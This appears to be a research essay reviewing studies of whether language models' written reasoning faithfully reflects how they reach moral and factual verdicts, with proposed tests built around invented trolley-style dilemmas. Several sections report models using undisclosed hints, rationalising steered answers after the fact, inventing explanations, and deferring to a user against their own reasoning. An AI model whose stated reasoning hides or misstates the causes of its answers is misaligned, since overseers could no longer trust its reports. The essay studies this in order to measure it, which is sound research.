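To test whether the early activity causes the answer as well as predicting it, Cox and colleagues used a method called steering. They added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the opposite answer. In every model and task, this changed more answers than an equally strong push in a random direction. The random push tended towards changing half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing.

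Steering often changed the reasoning too. One model had originally said that telling on people was inappropriate, but after steering it equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and judged it appropriate. This looks like post-hoc rationalisation, but such clear cases were a minority. In a sample of 200 traces where steering had produced a wrong answer, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as containing false claims that supported the new answer, 40 as containing true claims that didn't support it, and 108 as containing false claims that didn't support it. So in more than half of the sample, steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

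The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have changed the answer word directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (ICML 2026) found a similar pattern in three model families. As the models read each option, they formed a signal of how correct it seemed, and steering that signal made them invent reasoning for the chosen option. This was less common on maths questions that required several steps.

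Evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on one such model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than a random push. They suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer while writing out their reasoning. But in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode a reasoning model's decision to use an external tool before it wrote any text. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of those decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversal.

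Most of these tests used ordinary questions with a right answer. Cox and colleagues' study included a moral task, but it asks about actions such as "Keeping things clean", and the models got 79% to 90% of the answers right without reasoning. Such questions don't involve competing moral considerations, as the five sleepers and the fisherman do, so applying these results to dilemmas is an inference. Huang, Kwak and An trained probes on moral scenarios, but those probes decode which ethical theory the model is using at each step, not its eventual verdict.

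On easy questions, the probe may also be detecting a feature of the question rather than a decision. If the activations encode that an action is harmful, the probe can predict a verdict of "inappropriate" from that alone. Cox and colleagues accept much of this, and think the probes pick up general concepts such as implausibility, which then determine the answer.

### Causes that the trace leaves out

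Research on faithfulness began largely with evidence that models' reasoning omits factors that influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt could change a model's answer, which the model then justified plausibly without mentioning those features. Chen and colleagues extended this to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* notes that the problem appeared even in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Cox and colleagues cite the finding that these models used hints about the answer but often disclosed them less than 20% of the time.

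More recently, Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning does not mention it. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the first part of that trace. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

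The hint therefore influenced the traces without being mentioned in them. A character's name could affect a moral verdict in the same way, by making the model emphasize one fact more than another. Searching the traces for mentions of Carla or Denise wouldn't detect this. Testers would have to compare the verdicts, or the facts the model mentions, under each name.

Hao and colleagues found that explanations given afterwards can be less informative than the reasoning trace. When asked why Einstein was missing from the list, the models acknowledged the absurd reason only 1% to 18% of the time, although it was in the trace. They acknowledged the plausible reason more often, from 14% of the time for Qwen3-8B to 71% for Qwen3-235B. A typical invented explanation was that the list aimed for a diversity of fields. A moral justification written after the verdict may also be less informative than the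 trace.

### Why an early answer and a useful trace are compatible

A model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still depend on the reasoning. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, but editing the reasoning changed 52% to 78% of those answers.

A model's activations before it starts writing also can't explain why it gives different verdicts on the same dilemma, because they depend only on the prompt. If the model answers yes to Carla's dilemma in 60 runs and no in 40, those activations were the same in all 100. A probe couldn't have distinguished the runs from them, so the difference must have arisen while the model was writing.

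Divided dilemmas are therefore the best cases for testing what the reasoning does. A tester could cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and sample the verdict many times from each cut. If the chance of a yes jumps to nearly 100% after an opening line such as "She should open it" and stays there, the rest of the trace is probably a defence of that line. If the chance rises after a sentence comparing five deaths with one, the comparison probably helped to decide the verdict.

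Reasoning text may accurately describe what produced a verdict even if it had no effect on that verdict. A model could compare five lives with one as it processes the story, reach the verdict "yes", and then write out the same comparison. Removing the text wouldn't change the verdict. The replacement tests can't detect this accuracy, but testers can look for it by changing the dilemma and checking whether the verdict still follows from the principle given in the text.

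## Testing whether the cited principle predicts the verdict

If a model's cited principle accurately describes how it judges, someone who knows the principle should be able to predict the model's verdict on an altered case. To check this, a tester gives the model a dilemma and records its verdict and cited principle. A person or a second model then works out what verdict that principle implies for an altered version of the dilemma. The tester asks the original model for its own verdict on the altered version in a new conversation and checks whether it matches the implied one. The tester then compares the match rate, which is the share of altered cases where the two verdicts agree, with reasoning off and on.

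The judge shouldn't know the model's verdict on the altered version, because a judge who knew it could easily interpret a vague principle to fit. The judge also shouldn't know which reasoning setting produced the principle, so the model should state it in a single sentence in both settings. A long trace would reveal the setting and offer extra clues. Lee and colleagues' principle-first prompt bans answer words and action verbs, which would also be useful here to stop a model from restating its verdict as a principle.

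Suppose the only way for Carla to save the five sleepers is to push a bystander into the sluice, where his body will jam the gate. The model's verdict is no, and the principle it cites is "Save as many people as possible, but never by using a person as a means." As a rough test, a plan uses someone as a means if it wouldn't work without that person there.

| Altered version | What the principle implies | Reason |
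|---|---|---|
| Fifty sleepers instead of five | No | The plan still needs the bystander's body |
| Carla becomes Denise | No | Nothing relevant has changed |
| Carla can divert the water down a side channel, drowning a fisherman | Yes | The plan would work without the fisherman |
| The bystander offers to be pushed | Unclear | The principle doesn't mention consent |

A model whose verdict is "no" for every version matches the principle in two of the three clear cases. But anyone could predict those two by assuming the verdict stays the same. Only the side channel case tests the principle, so testers should report the match rate separately for cases where the principle predicts a change.

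The first half of the principle matters too, because "Never use a person as a means" rules out pushing the bystander but doesn't require Carla to drown the fisherman. A model that cited only this rule could consistently refuse to open the side channel, since the refusal might rest on another objection to killing.

### Vague principles and later exceptions

Some principles fit any verdict. "Choose the option that best respects everyone involved" could support opening the gate or leaving it shut. If the judge has to guess, it will probably use its own moral views, and the match rate will then measure how far the judge and the model agree. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses the term "unsimulatable" for cases where a reader can't infer the model's answer from its explanation. A moral test also needs to let the judge mark a case as unsimulatable instead of guessing.

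Testers have to report how often the judge finds that a principle doesn't settle a case, because reasoning might make principles more hedged. Suppose, with invented figures, that the principles from direct answers settle 80 of 100 altered cases and match the verdict in 60 of those 80, a rate of 75%. After reasoning, the principles settle only 50 of the 100 cases and match the verdict in 42, a rate of 84%. The match rate rises, but the principles correctly predict 18 fewer verdicts.

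A model can also defend its principle by adding an exception. If it tells Carla to push the bystander when there are fifty sleepers, it may explain that the rule doesn't apply when enough lives are at stake. The tester should still count a mismatch, because the amended principle, though a respectable moral view, differs from the one the model originally gave. The tester can then try the amended principle on a new case, such as one with five hundred sleepers. If the model tells Carla not to push there, it probably added the exception only to justify its earlier verdict.

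*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) replaces part of the judge's work with formal logic. It translates moral responses into statements about what is obligatory or permissible, then checks them for contradictions. The check is mechanical, but someone still has to decide whether pushing the bystander counts as "using" him before putting the response into symbols.

### Does the principle add anything?

A high match rate means little without a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees the model's original answer and guesses the model's answer to a new question. It then guesses again after reading the explanation, so any improvement comes from the explanation.

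A stricter baseline uses a principle that the same model cited for the same verdict on another dilemma. If a principle from a case about rationing medicine predicts the verdicts on Carla's dilemma as well as the principle cited for her case, the match reflects the model's general habits and is weak evidence of its reason in this case.

The nearest thing to a full test comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for answers and explanations on seven sets of questions. Six sets were about matters such as whether a patient had heart disease, and one was about whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Five other models tried to predict each model's answers to similar questions, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

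gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the models, but the average for the moral dilemmas was 6%, the lowest of the seven sets. Explanations of moral choices made the predictions worse for all the Gemma models.

In one dilemma, the car could carry on into a barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve, killing four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry on, and both cited a preference for not actively steering into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve, which the cited principle did not predict. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have contributed to the change.

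Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one another model had written for the same answer. These borrowed explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from having any plausible explanation. On the moral dilemmas, a model's own explanation was only 0.9 percentage points better than a borrowed one.

They repeated this comparison at different reasoning settings for two models, which makes it a same-model comparison.

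| Model | Reasoning | Gain from own explanation | Gain from the other model's | Advantage of own (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 33.9% | 30.5% | 3.4 points (1.7 to 4.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High | 39.8% | 33.4% | 6.4 points (4.9 to 8.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 31.6% | 22.7% | 8.9 points (4.5 to 13.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 36.4% | 30.7% | 5.7 points (4.2 to 7.2) |

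Reasoning may have made Claude's explanations slightly more informative about Claude, but there is no sign of this for GPT-5.2. The figures combine all seven sets of questions, so they can't show the effect on the moral set alone. About half the prompts also asked for the explanation before the answer, so many answers with reasoning set to "none" still followed some written reasoning, which could hide part of the effect.

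Other results on explanations are mixed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both human and model predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that ordinary explanations did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific and often wrong.

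The explanation that best predicts a model's verdict may not contain a moral principle. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model judging someone who ate a donut that their husband was saving. After training, the model reasoned that this was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would defer to the user's opinion and gave the opposite verdict. Its reasoning predicted its behaviour better than before because it disclosed this deference, even though deference is a bad reason for a moral verdict.

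### Reasons before and after the choice

Samway and colleagues studied the reasons language models give, using 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car must save one of two groups. A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight were about duties, such as treating everyone as equals or protecting the vulnerable.

About 62% of the models' reasons were outcome-based when they explained a choice they had already made, compared with about 53% when they reasoned before choosing. Averaged across all the models, the reasoning before a choice was therefore split almost evenly between outcome-based and duty-based reasons. Samway and colleagues describe this reasoning as mainly duty-based, which is true of several models but not of the average.

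Neither set of reasons should be treated as the cause of the choice. The choices also differed when the groups were unequal. Models that reasoned first scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, compared with 0.64 when they chose first. A model that has just saved one doctor over five criminals has to defend that choice, and it can do so with an outcome-based reason, such as the doctor's future contribution to society. Comparing the reasons only where both orders led to the same choice would remove this problem. The prompts also differed in wording, because the researchers had to rename the "Scratchpad" section "Reasoning" to stop models from filling it in first.

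Models cited more duties and also saved more lives, partly because treating everyone as equals counts as a duty but is also a good reason to save five people over one. Models that cited this duty more often saved the larger group more often. A judge therefore can't predict what a model will choose just from knowing that its reason is duty-based.

The reasons models gave before choosing correlated more strongly with their choices than the reasons they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful. But the correlations compare whole models. A model that often mentions numbers may often save the larger group, even if its reason in one dilemma doesn't predict its choice in the next.

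Every model gave more duty-based reasons when the groups were equal in size and more outcome-based reasons when they weren't, and the contrast was sharper in more capable models. This needn't be inconsistent, because the principle "save more people, and treat them as equals if the numbers are the same" would produce both kinds of reason.

The second half of that principle can be tested, because it implies that a choice between groups of equal size shouldn't depend on who is in them. Some published examples may not fit this. One model wrote that a coin flip would be best for choosing between two homeless people and two executives, then chose the homeless people because they might find it harder to recover. Another concluded that it might be slightly better to save the group of higher social standing, but saved five homeless people over five other men. To check whether a model that cites equality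 follows it, testers would need to repeat each dilemma many times and swap the order of the groups.

For two of the six reasoning models, both Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, the researchers compared the results with those of the same models prompted to reason step by step. With thinking on, the balance of reasons moved towards outcomes by 17 and 22 points, while the score for saving the larger group rose only from 0.92 to 0.94 and from 0.95 to 1.00. The scores had little room to rise, but the result resembles Madur's finding that framework labels changed more often than verdicts.

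### When the reason sounds better than the choice

Kasat, Singh and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether prompting changes how sophisticated a justification sounds. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas with three different prompts, and a judge model placed each justification on Kohlberg's six-stage scale. The average stage was 5.20 when they only asked the question, 5.48 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when they asked the model to answer as a moral philosopher. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

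That is weak evidence that prompting has no effect. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average by 0.28, nearly as much as the 0.33 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas, and the scores were too close to the top of the scale to rise much further.

The researchers report that the mismatch between high-stage reasons and lower-stage choices was smallest in two large reasoning-tuned models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. But it was among the largest in GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before it answers, so reasoning training can't fully explain the difference.

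The bigger problem is that Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In the Heinz dilemma, a man can't afford a drug that could save his dying wife, and he considers stealing it. One person might say he should steal it because life matters more than property, and another might say he shouldn't because everybody's rights deserve respect. Both reasons are principled, so if a test labels either choice "low-stage", it could count a model as inconsistent even when the model's choice follows from its reason. I therefore wouldn't rely much on the mismatch scores. Checking whether the model made the choice its stated reason implies would avoid this problem.

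The reasoning-tuned models wrote an average of 387 words per answer, compared with 241 for ordinary chat models. We can't tell from length or stage whether the justification fits the verdict any better.

### Switching theories while reasoning

A principle is harder to test if it changes halfway through the reasoning. Huang, Kwak and An had three models reason about 1,200 everyday moral scenarios in four set steps. A scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The leading theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of moves between steps, and fewer than one in five answers kept the same leading theory throughout.

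Much of this switching may come from the method. The leading theory at a step typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could put another theory ahead. The third step also included an instruction to consider multiple perspectives, and all three models moved towards utilitarian reasons at that step.

Switching could also be a sign that competing considerations are being weighed. The reasoning might start with the fact that Carla would be killing the fisherman, then turn to the five sleepers, and conclude that the duty not to kill gives way when five lives are at stake, as a sensible person's reasoning might. Human annotators judged 94.4% of the switches logically justified. They also gave switching and non-switching answers almost identical ratings for overall coherence, though their ratings agreed with one another only modestly.

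The evidence that switching theories is harmful comes from a test of persuasion. The researchers challenged 20 answers that kept to one theory and 20 that switched, using three kinds of persuasive message on each. The models changed their position in 88.3% of challenges to switching answers and 68.3% of challenges to steady ones (p = 0.015). Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences, which succeeded 80% of the time against switching answers and 40% against steady ones.

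That test treats three challenges to the same answer as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A "change" could also be a modification short of a reversal. The difficulty of the dilemmas could explain the link, as it could with self-checking. If a message contains a good argument, changing position may be the right response.

The prediction test is a better way to tell whether a model is weighing competing considerations or just being inconsistent. If it is weighing five lives against the duty not to kill, its final statement should predict its verdict when there is one sleeper instead of five. If it is only using whichever theory suits the case, its final statement will predict that verdict no better than a principle taken from another dilemma.

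### Can the model apply its own principle?

A mismatch could also mean that the model can't work out what its principle implies. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill using arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories. They asked 12 models either to derive an argument's conclusion from its premises or to supply the premises for its conclusion. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalising missing and superfluous claims.

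The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and every one scored lower on conclusions than on premises. But much of the problem was the format, as models often listed several conclusions when the answer key had one. In a follow-up with five newer models, telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply raised its score from 0.51 to 0.66. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under its most favourable conditions.

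Removing the source text barely hurt the scores and often improved them, which suggests the models already knew these famous arguments. Kierans and colleagues accept that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. They also didn't compare the same model with reasoning turned off and on.

Testers can check this by giving the model its own principle and the altered dilemma in a separate conversation, and asking only what the principle implies. Suppose the model's own verdict was that Carla may not open the side channel. If it correctly answers in the separate conversation that its principle allows her to, it can work out what the principle implies but didn't follow it. If it gets the implication wrong, the mismatch may only reflect a failure to apply the principle.

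### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked models to cite a principle, changed morally relevant features of the case, and compared the same model with reasoning on and off. Mayne and colleagues come closest, but they chose altered cases for their similarity to the originals and didn't report the effect of reasoning on moral dilemmas separately. Madur collected one-sentence principles from five models with thinking off and on, but didn't check what those principles implied for other cases. The responses are public, so someone could run that check as a small pilot on the paraphrase pairs and demographic sets.

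A full experiment would use newly written dilemmas and test the same altered versions of each in both modes. One version might change the number of people saved, another whether the victim is used as a means, and others whether there was consent or an earlier promise. Some should change only a name or the wording. The judge would decide which changes matter under each cited principle, and the tester would run every version several times. About 160 dilemmas would be enough to detect a ten-point change in the match rate, based on the earlier sample-size formula with a variance of 0.2.

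The experiment should also test each mode's principles against the other mode's verdicts. Otherwise, a higher match rate could mean either that reasoning produced better principles or only that it made the verdicts more regular. These invented match rates show the difference.

| Source of the principle | Match with direct verdicts | Match with verdicts after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 65% | 76% |
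| Answers after reasoning | 66% | 77% |

The principles from direct answers predict the verdicts after reasoning almost as well as the principles cited after reasoning do, so the principles themselves have hardly improved. A tester who compared only 65% with 77% would miss this and conclude that reasoning had brought principles and verdicts closer together. The evidence for the guidance hypothesis would be much better if the bottom-right figure were 77% and the other three were all about 65%, because the verdicts after reasoning would then fit the principles cited with them, not just any principle the model tends to cite. If all four figures were about 65% and the justifications had merely grown longer, the elaboration hypothesis would look more likely.
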